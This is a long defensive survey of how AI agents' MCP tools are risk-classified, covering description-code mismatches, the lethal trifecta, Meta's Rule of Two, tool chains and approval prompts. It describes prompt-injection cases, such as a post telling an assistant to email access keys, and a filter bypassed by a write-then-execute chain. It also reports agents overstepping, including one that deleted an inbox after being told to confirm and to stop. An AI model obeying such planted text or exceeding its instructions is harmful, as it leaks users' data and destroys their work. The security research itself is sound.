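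A description can also be wrong. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, a study from Fudan University, define description-code inconsistency by two conditions. A tool is inconsistent if the function its author describes differs from the function in the code, or if running it has effects that the author hasn't disclosed:

(described function ≠ actual function) or (actual effects ⊄ described effects)

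The condition on effects works in only one direction. An author who warns of an effect that never happens doesn't breach it, but one who leaves out a real effect does. The researchers divide inconsistencies into seven subtypes and illustrate them with a tool for finding local files by name:

| Subtype | Example |
|---|---|
| Undeclared function | The tool also searches cloud storage |
| Overclaimed function | The author mentions cloud storage, but the code searches only local files |
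| Misclaimed function | The tool deletes the file |
| Ambiguous function | The author writes only "Process local files" |
| Undeclared use of resources | The tool first indexes the whole disk |
| Undeclared change | The tool opens the folder's permissions to everyone |
| Undeclared data leak | The tool uploads the user's query to a remote server |

The researchers took 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. Their program, DCIChecker, found 1,907 of the tools inconsistent, or 9.93%. Another 2,170 tools had no description to compare, so the rate among tools with descriptions was 11.20%. The program found at least one inconsistent tool on 35% of the servers.

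Most of these errors don't hide a danger. In the largest group, 35% of the cases, the tool's author claimed more than the code could do, which usually means a task fails. Undeclared effects were the main fault in about a quarter of the cases, or about 2.8% of the tools with descriptions.

However, overclaiming is serious when the missing function is a safeguard. One tool for placing orders on a financial exchange was described as asking for the user's explicit approval first, but its code submitted the order immediately. A host that relied on the description might have skipped its own confirmation. Another tool was described as converting PDF files on the user's machine, but it uploaded them to an outside service. A labeller who trusted that description would have answered "no" when asked whether the tool can send information out.

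DCIChecker gives a model a tool's description and its code, including the functions the code calls. One prompt asks the model whether the two are consistent, and another asks whether they are inconsistent. If the answers conflict, a third prompt asks the model to weigh the reasons given for each. In a test on 400 tools, the model found only 47% of the real inconsistencies when asked about consistency. When asked about inconsistency, it found all of them, but about a fifth of the inconsistencies it reported were not real. Labeling tools with a single prompt therefore risks either missing real inconsistencies or reporting false ones.

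With all three prompts, 96.00% of the tools that DCIChecker called inconsistent really were, and it found 97.46% of the real cases. The 97.46% is probably too high for ordinary use. The researchers chose 200 tools with each verdict, whereas in the full collection DCIChecker called 15,123 tools consistent and only 1,907 inconsistent. It had wrongly cleared 5 of the 200 it called consistent, or 2.5%. At that rate it would have missed about 380 cases in the full collection and correctly found about 1,830:

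1,830 ÷ (1,830 + 380) ≈ 0.83

By this estimate, DCIChecker finds about 83% of the real cases, and about 13% of tools with descriptions are inconsistent. The estimate is rough because it is based on five errors.

The faults also cluster by server. Servers with three or more inconsistent tools made up 8% of the total but accounted for 60% of the cases. A reviewer who finds one bad description therefore has good reason to check the server's other tools next.

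### Searching the code for excess ability

A reviewer can also ignore the description and check what the code can do. The search program by Huang and colleagues took under two seconds in one test, so a marketplace could run it on every submission. Their sandbox for running servers is harder to set up, because it needs a Linux machine, special privileges and some manual preparation. The search can flag harmless code that contains a risky keyword, and it can miss a command that the programmer calls indirectly.

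A powerful ability isn't necessarily excessive. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the program rates a financial server as high-risk for reading files, although the server's purpose is to read local reports. Their recommendation to restrict the server to the folder it needs is more useful than the rating. A reviewer still needs a tool's description to learn its purpose, even if the description isn't reliable.

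Other audits look for programming flaws that an attacker could exploit. In *MCP-in-SoS*, Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) ran several code analysers on 222 Python repositories and found at least one recognised type of weakness in 86.0% of them. That is a good reason to sandbox MCP servers in general. But a label that applies to so many servers does little to distinguish risky servers from safe ones, and an analyser's warning doesn't prove that anybody could exploit the flaw.

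Scanning programs differ in how many of their warnings prove correct. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) covers 90,200 tools and reports that 124 of 150 sampled findings (83%) were confirmed in a sandbox. Afsar cites another study in which fewer than half of the sampled alerts from existing scanners proved correct. A marketplace should therefore have someone reproduce a finding before rejecting a plugin because of it.

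A clean scan is also weak evidence that a tool is safe. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) tested two existing scanners on 120 malicious servers built for the study. One, mcp-scan, detected only four, all of which had malicious instructions in their tool descriptions.

Thorough analysis also takes time. The program in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* slowed down markedly on projects of more than 3,000 lines. Analysts cannot inspect the code that a remote server runs, and according to Afsar, half the servers in the registry were available only remotely by August 2026. *Exposed by Design* (2026) lists earlier audits of 67,057 registry entries and 39,884 repositories, neither of which tested a running server.

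### A procedure for labelling

Suppose a marketplace has 500 tools to label. It should first write down each question with a definition and a few borderline examples. Two labellers should then answer the questions separately for the same tools, using the code when it is available. The labellers can be people or models, but models should come from different companies, as in Yao and colleagues' study, because two copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes.

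The marketplace can also include some tools whose correct labels are already known. Yao and colleagues altered the code of 20 real tools so that each required a known kind of confirmation, left four unaltered and wrote 30 artificial servers. Both models labelled all of them correctly. This showed that the models could recognise the kinds of confirmation in clear cases, but it did not show that they would agree with people on borderline ones.

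The next step is to measure agreement, with a separate kappa for each question, because an average could hide one bad question among several good ones. If a dangerous answer is rare, the sample should include extra tools that are likely to have it, so that there are enough cases to judge by. The acceptable kappa depends on how the answers will be used. A question that decides whether a tool may delete files without asking should meet a higher standard than one that only helps people search the catalogue.

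To settle a dispute, a third labeller should go back to the code, as a third model did for Yao and colleagues. People should then check a sample of the final labels, including those that both labellers agreed on. Yao and colleagues had two people label 60 tools without seeing the models' answers. The people were sure whether 56 of these were destructive, and they agreed with the models on 51 of the 56. In the other five cases, the models had called a tool destructive, but the people thought its action, such as renaming a project, was reversible or harmless. The models shared this bias, so the kappa between them could not have revealed it.

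Such patterns show which definitions need rewriting. The marketplace might add that a change counts as destructive only if the user can't easily restore the earlier state, which would settle the case of the renamed project. It could replace generality, on which Stein's experts did poorly, with two narrower questions about whether the tool can open any web address and whether it can run any program. The labellers should try the new wording on fresh tools, because they already know the difficult cases in the old sample.

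Some disputes will remain, and some code will stay hidden. The marketplace should put those tools in the more cautious class and record the answer as "unknown", not "yes". Trofimov and Novikov's census similarly separated authors who had answered "no" from those who hadn't answered. Recording "unknown" separately lets the marketplace distinguish tools known to be dangerous from those that merely lack evidence. For example, a stranger's remote email tool would stay in the class for tools that can send and delete until the marketplace had confirmed that its login permits only reading.

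## Rate the tools that run together

A host has to classify the whole session as well as each tool, because tools can be riskier together than alone. Giving the session the highest class of any tool in it can underrate the risk, even when every tool is labeled correctly. Among the four example tools, search_emails and fetch_web_page are both read-only, so a scheme based on write access puts each in its lowest class and would put the pair there too. But an email from a stranger could tell the model to copy the user's other messages into a web address and fetch it. Together the two tools can leak a whole mailbox, which neither could do alone.

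### The lethal trifecta

The best-known description of this danger comes from the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection". Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three abilities that let an attacker steal data when one agent has them all:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data away

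The last ability is easy to overlook. A tool has it if it can call another service, load an image from the web or give the user a link to click. GitHub's official MCP server had all three abilities. It could read public issues, which anyone can file, as well as the user's private code, and it could open pull requests (proposed changes to a project) that exposed what it had read.

Willison lists 17 products in which researchers had found this kind of leak since April 2023. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. Users who combine tools from several vendors can't count on such a fix, because no vendor controls the whole set.

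The four questions about each tool already cover the three abilities, so a host can combine the answers:

| Pair | Private data | Strangers' text | Way out | Trifecta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| search_emails, fetch_web_page | Yes | Yes | Yes | Complete |
| search_emails, send_email | Yes | Yes | Yes | Complete |
| search_emails, delete_file | Yes | Yes | No | Incomplete |
| fetch_web_page, send_email | No | Yes | Yes | Incomplete |
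| fetch_web_page, delete_file | No | Yes | Yes | Incomplete |
| send_email, delete_file | No | No | Yes | Incomplete |

No single tool completes the trifecta, and a larger set completes it only if it contains one of the first two pairs. Six of the 15 possible sets of one to four tools therefore complete it. All six include search_emails, the only one of the four tools that returns private data, so a host that removed it could run the other three together without this risk.

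Adding delete_file never changes the result, because the trifecta covers only data theft. If an agent has both search_emails and delete_file, a hostile email could still make it wipe the user's disk.

### Add up the abilities

Real sessions have many more than four tools. In Trofimov and Novikov's census, the median server offered 11, so a user with three typical servers has 33. The number of combinations grows quickly:

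pairs: 33 × 32 ÷ 2 = 528

triples: 33 × 32 × 31 ÷ 6 = 5,456

Most of these combinations span more than one server, including 363 of the pairs and 4,961 of the triples. Someone who reviews one server at a time will miss them.

Fortunately, the host doesn't need to check the combinations one by one. It can give each tool t a set of flags F(t), one for each of the three abilities the tool has, and take the union:

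F(session) = F(t₁) ∪ F(t₂) ∪ … ∪ F(t₃₃)

The session completes the trifecta if the union contains all three flags. This check takes 99 yes-or-no entries and misses no combination, because if any set of tools has all three abilities, so does the union. At most three tools are needed to supply all three flags. Adding a tool can't remove a flag from the union, so it can raise the session's class but never lower it.

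The Model Context Protocol maintainers quote a reader who suggested nearly the same three flags, under the names reads_private_data, sees_untrusted_content and can_exfiltrate.

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, measured how the three abilities are spread across 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers. A model flagged tools based on their descriptions, and three reviewers checked its answers. By their descriptions, 5,666 tools appeared to have at least one of the abilities. The researchers then called these tools, using planted test data where they could, and confirmed at least one ability in 1,062. Of these, 487 brought in outside text, 406 read private data and 190 sent data out. Only two tools did all three, and only two servers had the full set, so a reviewer who checked each server separately for the trifecta would have passed the other 1,358.

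The confirmed counts are probably too low. About 30% of the servers needed logins that the researchers had trouble getting, and others failed to run. The researchers also seem to have treated most web-fetching tools as able to bring text in but not send data out, although an attacker can send data out by hiding it in the web address the tool requests.

To test whether the combinations were dangerous in practice, Zhao and colleagues built ten chains, each with one tool per ability. They planted instructions in content that the first tool would read, turned off human approval and tried each chain ten times. Nine chains leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The chain that never leaked combined a web scraper, a project board and a music catalogue. The researchers think the model was unlikely to use such unrelated tools together. A host can use the union to tell whether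 a leak is possible, but needs other evidence to judge how likely it is.

### Raise the class as the session runs

A session that has the three abilities hasn't necessarily used them. If the model has read nothing from strangers, no stranger's instruction can be steering it. The MCP maintainers suggest that a host could treat a session as "tainted" once a tool has brought in untrusted content, and tighten its approvals from then on. As an algorithm, with two classes called normal and guarded:

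1. Start the session in the normal class, with no record of private data.
2. After each call, move the session to the guarded class if the tool can return strangers' text. If the tool can return private data, record that too.
3. Before each call in the guarded class, hold the call for approval if the tool can make changes that are hard to undo. Also hold it if the tool can send information out and the session has a record of private data.
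4. Don't lower the class or erase the record until the session ends.

In Zhao and colleagues' main example of the algorithm, a user asks for the latest social media posts about a conference. One post contains instructions for any AI assistant to run a "routine diagnostic" by reading a settings file, which contains access keys, and emailing it to a certain address. When the agent reads the post, the session moves to the guarded class, and reading the file then adds the record of private data. The host then holds the email, and the user can see that it is going to a stranger. If the user had asked the agent to email a colleague before it read any posts, the message would have gone out without interruption.

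If the user pastes in a confidential document, the session should start with private data already on its record. If a tool comes from an author the host doesn't trust, the session should start in the guarded class, because the tool's description may contain an injection.

Flags on tools are also crude, since they have to cover everything a tool might return. A mailbox search that finds one message from a colleague raises the class just as much as one that finds spam. Trust and Sensitivity Annotations, a draft proposal by people from GitHub and OpenAI who had run into this kind of gap, would let servers label results as well. Labels could cover how sensitive a result is, whether it is private, whether it came from the open world and where it originated. Each message in a list of search results could have its own labels. The host would carry the labels through the session, and the sensitivity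 level could rise but not fall, much as in step 4. The host could then refuse to send anything private to an open-world tool.

This was one of five open proposals in March 2026. Another was a broad set of labels for governance and user interfaces. The other three each added a single hint, one for unsafe output, one for secrets and one for trust.

The server would still write these labels, so a host should treat them like labels on tools. A host can use an unknown server's labels to raise the session's class but should not rely on them to keep it low.

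### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the trifecta to cover damage as well as theft. Until there is a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

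An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously. It needs a person's approval or some other reliable check.

The rule flags search_emails combined with delete_file, which the trifecta does not. The mailbox supplies A and B, and deletion supplies C. The rule also flags fetch_web_page combined with delete_file if the disk holds anything important, because the disk is then a sensitive system.

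Meta's diagram originally marked every combination of two properties as "safe". In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) liked the rule but objected that an agent with untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes every system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without B could act freely only somewhere like a sealed sandbox. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection but makes B hard to apply, because somebody has to decide which systems matter. A social media account might count as sensitive for a politician but not for someone testing an app.

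Meta shows how to remove or limit each property in an email assistant. The assistant could read messages only from trusted senders, which removes A. It could run in a test environment with no real data, which removes B. Or it could send messages only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, which limits C. Each option keeps a different part of the service, so the developer can choose based on what users need.

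An agent can also change its configuration partway through a session. For example, it could research a topic on the open web, then permanently switch off outside communication before opening internal company files. A hostile instruction from the web might still be in its context, but the agent would have no way to send the files out.

### Combinations that flags miss

Flags work for the trifecta because it doesn't matter which tool supplies each ability. Other failures depend on how particular tools interact. Similarly, the security theorist Daryl McCullough showed in the 1980s that two systems could each satisfy a formal definition of secrecy and still leak information when connected.

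*Agent Smith in Action*, from November 2026, gives an example with two tools on one server. The first, write_file, saves any text to disk. The second, execute_command, runs commands but refuses any that contain forbidden words such as "rm", which deletes files. An attacker can save a script containing "rm" with write_file and then run it with execute_command. The command that starts the script contains no forbidden word, so it passes the check. Ordinary code analysis finds no link between the two tools because neither calls the other. The link appears only when a model or a user runs one after the other.

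The study's program, SCAN-MCP, looked for such chains on 10,121 MCP servers. For each server, it builds a graph in which every tool is a point. For each ordered pair of tools, it asks a language model whether the first tool's output or side effects could feed the second, and whether the first could create a condition the second needs. If either answer is yes, it draws an arrow from the first to the second. It follows the arrows to find chains of two to four tools. A chain has to start with a tool that takes untrusted input and end with one that can affect the server or the network, and data must pass along at least one arrow.

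SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws, and 8,422 of them (31%) were chains. To check the reports, the researchers sampled 100 servers and tried to reproduce each reported effect by hand in an isolated virtual machine. They confirmed 19 of the 20 chains and 105 of the 130 flaws in single tools. They then ran only the last tool of each confirmed chain, from the same starting state and with the same privileges. The harmful effect appeared in none of the 19 cases. This is the best evidence so far that rating tools one at a time misses real flaws.

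The 31% figure doesn't show how common such flaws are, because it is a share of the program's reports and the 19 confirmed chains came from only nine servers. No sampled chain came from a server with 50 or more tools, although such servers produced 31% of all chain reports. The program also misses chains. When the researchers turned off some of its filters, they confirmed eight more on the same 100 servers, so the full version had found at most 19 of 27.

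SCAN-MCP examines one server at a time, which is an important limit for hosts. In a session with three servers of 11 tools each, it would check 330 ordered pairs of tools and skip the other 726. The researchers left chains between servers for later work mainly because servers can share data in many ways that are hard to trace, such as through files, web requests and logins. Cost is a smaller obstacle. On one large server, each pair took 0.44 seconds and cost $0.00041, so at that rate all 1,056 pairs would take about eight minutes and cost 43 cents.

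It can also be unclear who should fix a chain. One confirmed chain used a browser server's tools to open an attacker's page, click its file selector and upload a private file from the user's machine. The server's vendor first called the report out of scope, but about two weeks later it fixed how the tool handled uploads.

Harmless results can also reveal a private fact when combined, which Shen and colleagues list as a separate threat. For example, a sports club's fixture list and a public address directory could together show when a player's house will be empty. A host that relied on flags would miss this, because neither tool returns private data.

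Trofimov and Novikov describe a trip in which a non-refundable €900 flight and a €700 hotel together exceed a €1,500 budget. No attacker is involved, and both tools do exactly what the agent asked. No flag on either tool could have revealed the problem, because the budget applies to the whole session.

A limit of €1,000 per booking would have allowed both. The host needs a limit for the whole session, and it has to set the money aside before each call:

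1,500 − 900 = 600, which is less than 700

If the host waited for the flight's confirmation before subtracting its price, the full €1,500 would still be available for the hotel booking. The host also has to know the price in advance, so the travel tools must offer quotes.

Even then, the hotel might sell its last room just after the agent buys the flight. Databases avoid this by having every participant confirm that it can complete its part before any of them goes ahead. Trofimov and Novikov point out that a host can't arrange this by itself if the bookings are irreversible. The airline and the hotel would both have to support it.

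Their other examples include an agent that reserves a meeting room in one branch of its work and sends invitations naming the room in another. If the first branch then fails and the agent cancels the reservation, the invitations name the wrong room, even though every call succeeded. To prevent this, the host would have to know that the invitations depended on the reservation and delay them until the reservation was certain.

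### Do these rules flag too many sessions?

Bowley argues in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents* that people don't yet appreciate how much the trifecta restricts the use of agents. An assistant that reads, summarises and answers email has all three abilities, and Meta introduces its rule with such an assistant as the example. A host would learn very little from a class that covers nearly every useful session.

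By a rough estimate from Zhao and colleagues' counts, three of their 1,360 servers picked at random would complete the trifecta, and so raise the flag, about 1% of the time. The figure rises to about 6% if every tool that brings in outside text can also send data out in a web address. But people don't pick servers at random. Zhao and colleagues consider a web fetcher, a file reader and Gmail a typical office setup, and those three complete the trifecta. So the objection holds for many of the sessions people want most.

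This objection is weaker against the algorithm than against a ban. The algorithm lets the email assistant search, read and summarise without interruption, and holds only calls that could leak data or do lasting damage. Developers can reduce the interruptions further by narrowing the tools, for example by letting send_email write only to the user. Users are less likely to give up abilities on their own. GitHub offers a read-only mode for its tools, but the Model Context Protocol maintainers report that only about 17% of users turn it on.

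A model's resistance to a few fixed texts is a weak reason to drop the rules and rely on better models instead. In Zhao and colleagues' tests of one popular chain, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts, while DeepSeek-R1 leaked data in 45 of 60. But the tests used only three fixed wordings of the attack. Willison reports on a study in which researchers kept changing their attacks to get past 12 published defences. The original results for most of the defences showed almost no successful attacks, but the adaptive attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

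The objection is strongest for agents that work in the background, because nobody is there to approve their calls. Meta admits that some of these uses are hard to fit into its rule and is studying whether a second, supervising agent could approve calls instead. Until that works reliably, developers will often have to limit what these agents can do. For example, an agent that handles email overnight could save its replies as drafts for the user to send in the morning.

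## Attach a rule to each class

A risk class has no effect until somebody attaches a rule to it. Whoever lists or runs a tool can let it run freely, require the user's consent, restrict what it can reach, or block it. The host applies the first two rules. A restriction can come from a sandbox, a network filter, or the login that another company issues. Usually a marketplace or an employer decides which tools to block.

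### Hints and controls

A read-only label is a hint that informs a decision, while a login that permits only reading is a control that takes effect whatever the model does. Treating a hint as a control can cause harm. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text for the model to interpret, and nothing outside the model blocked the deletions.

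Many rules are strictly enforced but rely on labels chosen by the tool's author. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line, has a setting that blocks any tool in a given app whose author has labelled it destructive. Vaughan's *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* describes this as a hard block, with no prompt for the user to click through. But the block depends on accurate labels, so a tool that wipes a database will still run if its author has labelled it harmless.

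### Who asks before a destructive call

Asking the user is a control only if some program holds the call until the user answers. Under MCP, either the host or the server can do this. The host can prompt the user before it forwards a call, and the server can use a feature called elicitation to send the host a question to show the user. Not every host supports elicitation, and the specification doesn't settle whether a server should proceed or refuse when the host can't relay its question.

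In November 2026 Yao and colleagues published a study that measured both sides from source code. They started with 29,242 GitHub repositories in the official registry and kept 17,554 that were public, unarchived originals in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript. From these they took the 200 with the most stars and 800 at random. Their search program flagged 1,995 tools as possibly destructive. They set aside 100 that they had used to develop the program and examined 366 of the rest, of which 269 were destructive. They then sorted the destructive tools into five tiers by what the server does under its default settings:

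| Tier | What the server does | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing | 70% |
| T1 | Labels the tool destructive but never asks | 20% |
| T2 | Requires a confirmation that the model can supply itself | 8.9% |
| T3 | Asks the user if the host can relay the question, and otherwise runs the tool | 0.2% |
| T4 | Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

An estimated 90% of destructive tools (95% confidence interval: 82% to 95%) have no server-side confirmation, and these make up the first two tiers, T0 and T1. The estimate includes tools that the search program missed. The split between T0 and T1 is much less certain because it depends heavily on a few repositories. T0 alone could be anywhere from 43% to 88%.

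T2 offers less protection than it appears to. A typical tool in this tier refuses the first call and requires the model to repeat it with an input such as "confirm=true", which the model can do without notifying anyone. In tests of an ordinary request to delete a note, run in one coding agent and four software kits for building agents, the model supplied the confirmation and the tool deleted the note. The user had asked for the deletion, so no harm resulted, but the same input would also have confirmed a mistaken deletion.

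Servers that ask a person to confirm a destructive action often go ahead without that confirmation when they can't ask. The researchers found 168 destructive tools that use elicitation by default. If the host can't relay the question, 100 of them accept a confirmation from the model, 30 run without any confirmation, and 38 refuse to run.

The researchers also traced what happens to an ordinary tool call in 41 popular open-source hosts, 25 applications and 16 software kits. In a default setup, 32 hosts had no approval step. These included all 16 kits, although 12 of the kits let developers add one. Seven applications, including VS Code and Gemini CLI, prompted the user before ordinary calls. Codex CLI decided from the tool's labels, and Qwen Code left the decision to a model.

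Server developers and application developers each tend to assume that the other's software will ask the user for confirmation. A server for the mapping program QGIS skips confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". A database server in the registry asks for confirmation before deleting an entire database, but deletes it anyway if the application can't show the request. Two of the applications, Cline and LibreChat, don't show such requests and don't prompt the user themselves by default. A user who connected that database server to either application could lose a database without being asked to confirm.

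### What each rule would change

Yao and colleagues then paired each destructive tool in their sample with each host. In 60.7% of the pairs with applications, the call would run with no approval. When they added seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, the share fell to 47.5%. That is almost exactly what one would expect if the seven let no destructive call through unchecked:

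60.7 × 25 ÷ 32 ≈ 47.4

People who use the best-known commercial products are therefore better protected than the first figure suggests, at least if the products work as documented. Each pair also counts equally, no matter how many people use it. The figures measure default settings and can't show how many deletions happen without consent.

They are more useful for comparing rules. The researchers calculated what would happen in the 25 open-source applications if hosts or servers changed their behaviour:

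| Rule | Destructive pairs that run unapproved | Destructive pairs that the server refuses | Harmless flagged pairs that trigger a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current defaults | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays servers' questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host asks unless a label marks the tool as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses unless a person has answered | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

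Relaying servers' questions to the user barely helps, because so few servers ask any. Making every destructive tool refuse to run would block most of them. It would sometimes block a call the user had just approved, because the server has no access to the host's approval prompt. The researchers suggest that the protocol let a host declare that it obtains approval, so that servers could refuse only when no one asks the user.

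The third rule consistently applies MCP's own cautious default. The remaining 5.4% are tools that their authors labelled read-only or non-destructive. A host could catch some of these by exempting only tools labelled read-only, but it would then ask more questions.

The last column shows the price. It covers tools that the search program flagged, often because of a verb in the name, but that turned out to be harmless. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls to flagged tools, five of them destructive, and the shares for pairs also hold for calls:

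extra questions about harmless calls: 95 × (0.826 − 0.325) ≈ 47.6

extra destructive calls held for approval: 5 × (0.607 − 0.054) ≈ 2.8

The user would answer about 17 needless questions for each additional destructive call the host held. Real sessions could involve more, because the program never flagged most harmless tools, and any of those without labels would also trigger a question. Authors could prevent many of these questions by labelling their tools.

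### Do people read the question?

The study recorded whether a person could refuse a call, not whether they would read the prompt. On Android, most people paid little attention to permissions, and recent data on agents are no more encouraging. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval.

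Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate proves little by itself. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one approval prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier model that judges each call in the user's place blocked 89% of the same commands.

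The testers were probably less careful than they would be at home, because none of their own work was at stake. Anthropic was also testing a feature that it wanted to make the default. Neither point explains why refusals became rarer in longer sessions, since the testers had as little to lose at the start as at the end.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a study of code review, supports the same conclusion. It followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agent-written code. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments. Approval of human-written code in the same repositories fell over that period, so the reviewers hadn't just become more lenient in general.

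Asking for approval too often also leads people to switch the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do (some reports involved both). For example, a prompt may show only that the agent will run a setup script, and not the dangerous commands inside it.

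People can instead decide in advance what an agent may do. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved each action separately, and another relied on an automated reviewer. A third group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

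The people with standing rules saw fewer prompts, 10.9 on average against 18.0 for those who approved each action. But they also blocked a smaller share of overreaching actions, 20 percentage points less than the people who approved each action and 14.5 less than the automated reviewer. The group's 35 members set four rules each and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which only postponed the decision. They faced 245 overreaching actions, of which 148 (60%) went through, 133 of them with the user's approval. The three designs differed in several ways, so Yan can't tell which feature caused the result. The result does show that people who are asked fewer questions don't necessarily answer them better.

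The content of approval prompts may matter as much as their number. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that prompts show whether the user could recover from an action, with stronger warnings where recovery is difficult. People may also supervise an agent by interrupting it. Anthropic (2026) told NIST that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more. Interrupting can work for a long coding job with a backup, but it comes too late for an email that has already been sent.

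Anthropic addresses this with the classifier, which it made the default for many Claude Code users in August and announced for most Claude apps in October. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Users chose between the two, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work they were doing.

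Classifiers also miss dangerous actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in an earlier test, the classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. It had usually detected the danger but misclassified the user as having consented. Anthropic concedes that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully, and still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

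### What the main directories require

A directory can apply a rule before any user faces a prompt. OpenAI and Anthropic both require labels and refuse some tools outright:

| | OpenAI's plugins | Anthropic's connectors |
|---|---|---|
| Required labels | Read-only, destructive and open-world, each marked true or false | A title, and read-only or destructive where it applies |
| Barred uses include | Transfers of money or cryptocurrency, investment trades, sales of digital goods | Transfers of money or other financial assets, most AI generation of images, video or audio |
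| Checks before listing | Developer's identity, automated scans, test cases, manual review | Automated scan, with tests of each tool only for some connectors |

OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* requires authors to mark a tool destructive if it can send something irreversibly, so a tool that sends email, a disputed case, would count as destructive. An undo function isn't enough to justify the milder label. The guidelines are less strict about reading. A tool confined to a private account may count as closed-world, so search_emails could truthfully carry that label even though strangers can write to the mailbox.

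In August OpenAI's *Plugins* required a detailed justification for each label, but the company has since dropped this requirement. Its reviewers can compare the labels with how the tools behave, and OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* lists a mismatch as a common reason for rejection. For a plugin with an MCP server, OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* asks for five test cases in which the plugin should act and three in which it shouldn't. For a plugin that can only search notes, one of those three might be a request to delete every note.

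Anthropic rejects any tool that combines reading and writing through a general-purpose request, even if its description explains which requests are safe. OpenAI forbids generic tools that can run operations its reviewers haven't seen individually. These rules make labels more useful, because one label can't describe a tool that can do anything. Tool authors have often left out even basic labels, and Anthropic's help pages have listed missing labels as the most common reason for rejection, accounting for 30% of cases.

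Both companies also restrict the text that the model reads. OpenAI bars descriptions that steer the model away from other plugins or recommend overly broad use, so Expedia's 2023 instruction to use its plugin for all travel queries would now break the rules. Anthropic bars hidden instructions and any software that directs Claude to fetch instructions from external sources, which excludes a skill that looks harmless but tells the agent to obey a web page.

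Anthropic reviews some connectors and plugins more closely than others. It scans connectors automatically and lists them as "Community" by default, but selects some for "Verified" review, in which people test every tool. A connector's tools run the same way under either label, so the labels are not separate risk classes for tool calls. For plugins, which can also contain skills, Anthropic runs a security scan on each version and holds some for a reviewer. It also warns users that there are limits to what it can review.

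The ban on money transfers is the clearest example of a rule that excludes a whole class of tools from the directory. Reviewers don't have to judge which payment tools are safe, but the ban also excludes legitimate ones. It applies only to the directory, so Claude users can still add servers from elsewhere. Anthropic advises testing those servers in a sandbox before giving them real data.

### Sandboxes or more labels

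Developers of autonomous agents tend to prefer sandboxes to asking users for approval, and the evidence on user fatigue supports that preference. A sandbox works as well on the hundredth call as on the first, and it still restricts a tool whose label is false. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that letting Claude Code run commands in a sandbox without asking reduced its permission prompts by 84%.

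Sandboxes have drawbacks too. Someone has to configure each new ability, and tools that need access to the network or the rest of the computer break the isolation. A sandbox on a laptop also can't recall a message once the agent has sent it through a remote mail server. An agent can also do the wrong thing within the permitted area. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed inside their workspace but did more than anyone had asked.

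Large organisations also have a good case for wanting more labels, since they can trust the labels on servers they run themselves. The Model Context Protocol maintainers give the example of a rule that blocks open-world tools once a session has accessed private data. A company can write that rule once and apply it to thousands of tools. But few hosts use the labels they already have, and adding more to the protocol will achieve little until that changes. In March the maintainers knew of no host that showed the labels in approval prompts, and Yao and colleagues found that a destructive label changed nothing in 39 of the 41 hosts they studied.

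The two camps are mostly dealing with different tools. Sandboxes suit code that runs on the user's machine, while tools that act on outside accounts need restricted logins, accurate labels and occasional questions. For the four example tools, a host could combine the approaches like this, with stricter rules when the session as a whole calls for them:

| Tool | Rule | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
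| search_emails | Run freely | A login that permits only reading |
| fetch_web_page | Run freely on approved sites and refuse others | A network filter |
| send_email | Ask, showing the recipient and the text, unless the recipient is the user | The host, which holds the call |
| delete_file | Run freely in one backed-up folder and refuse elsewhere | A sandbox limited to that folder |

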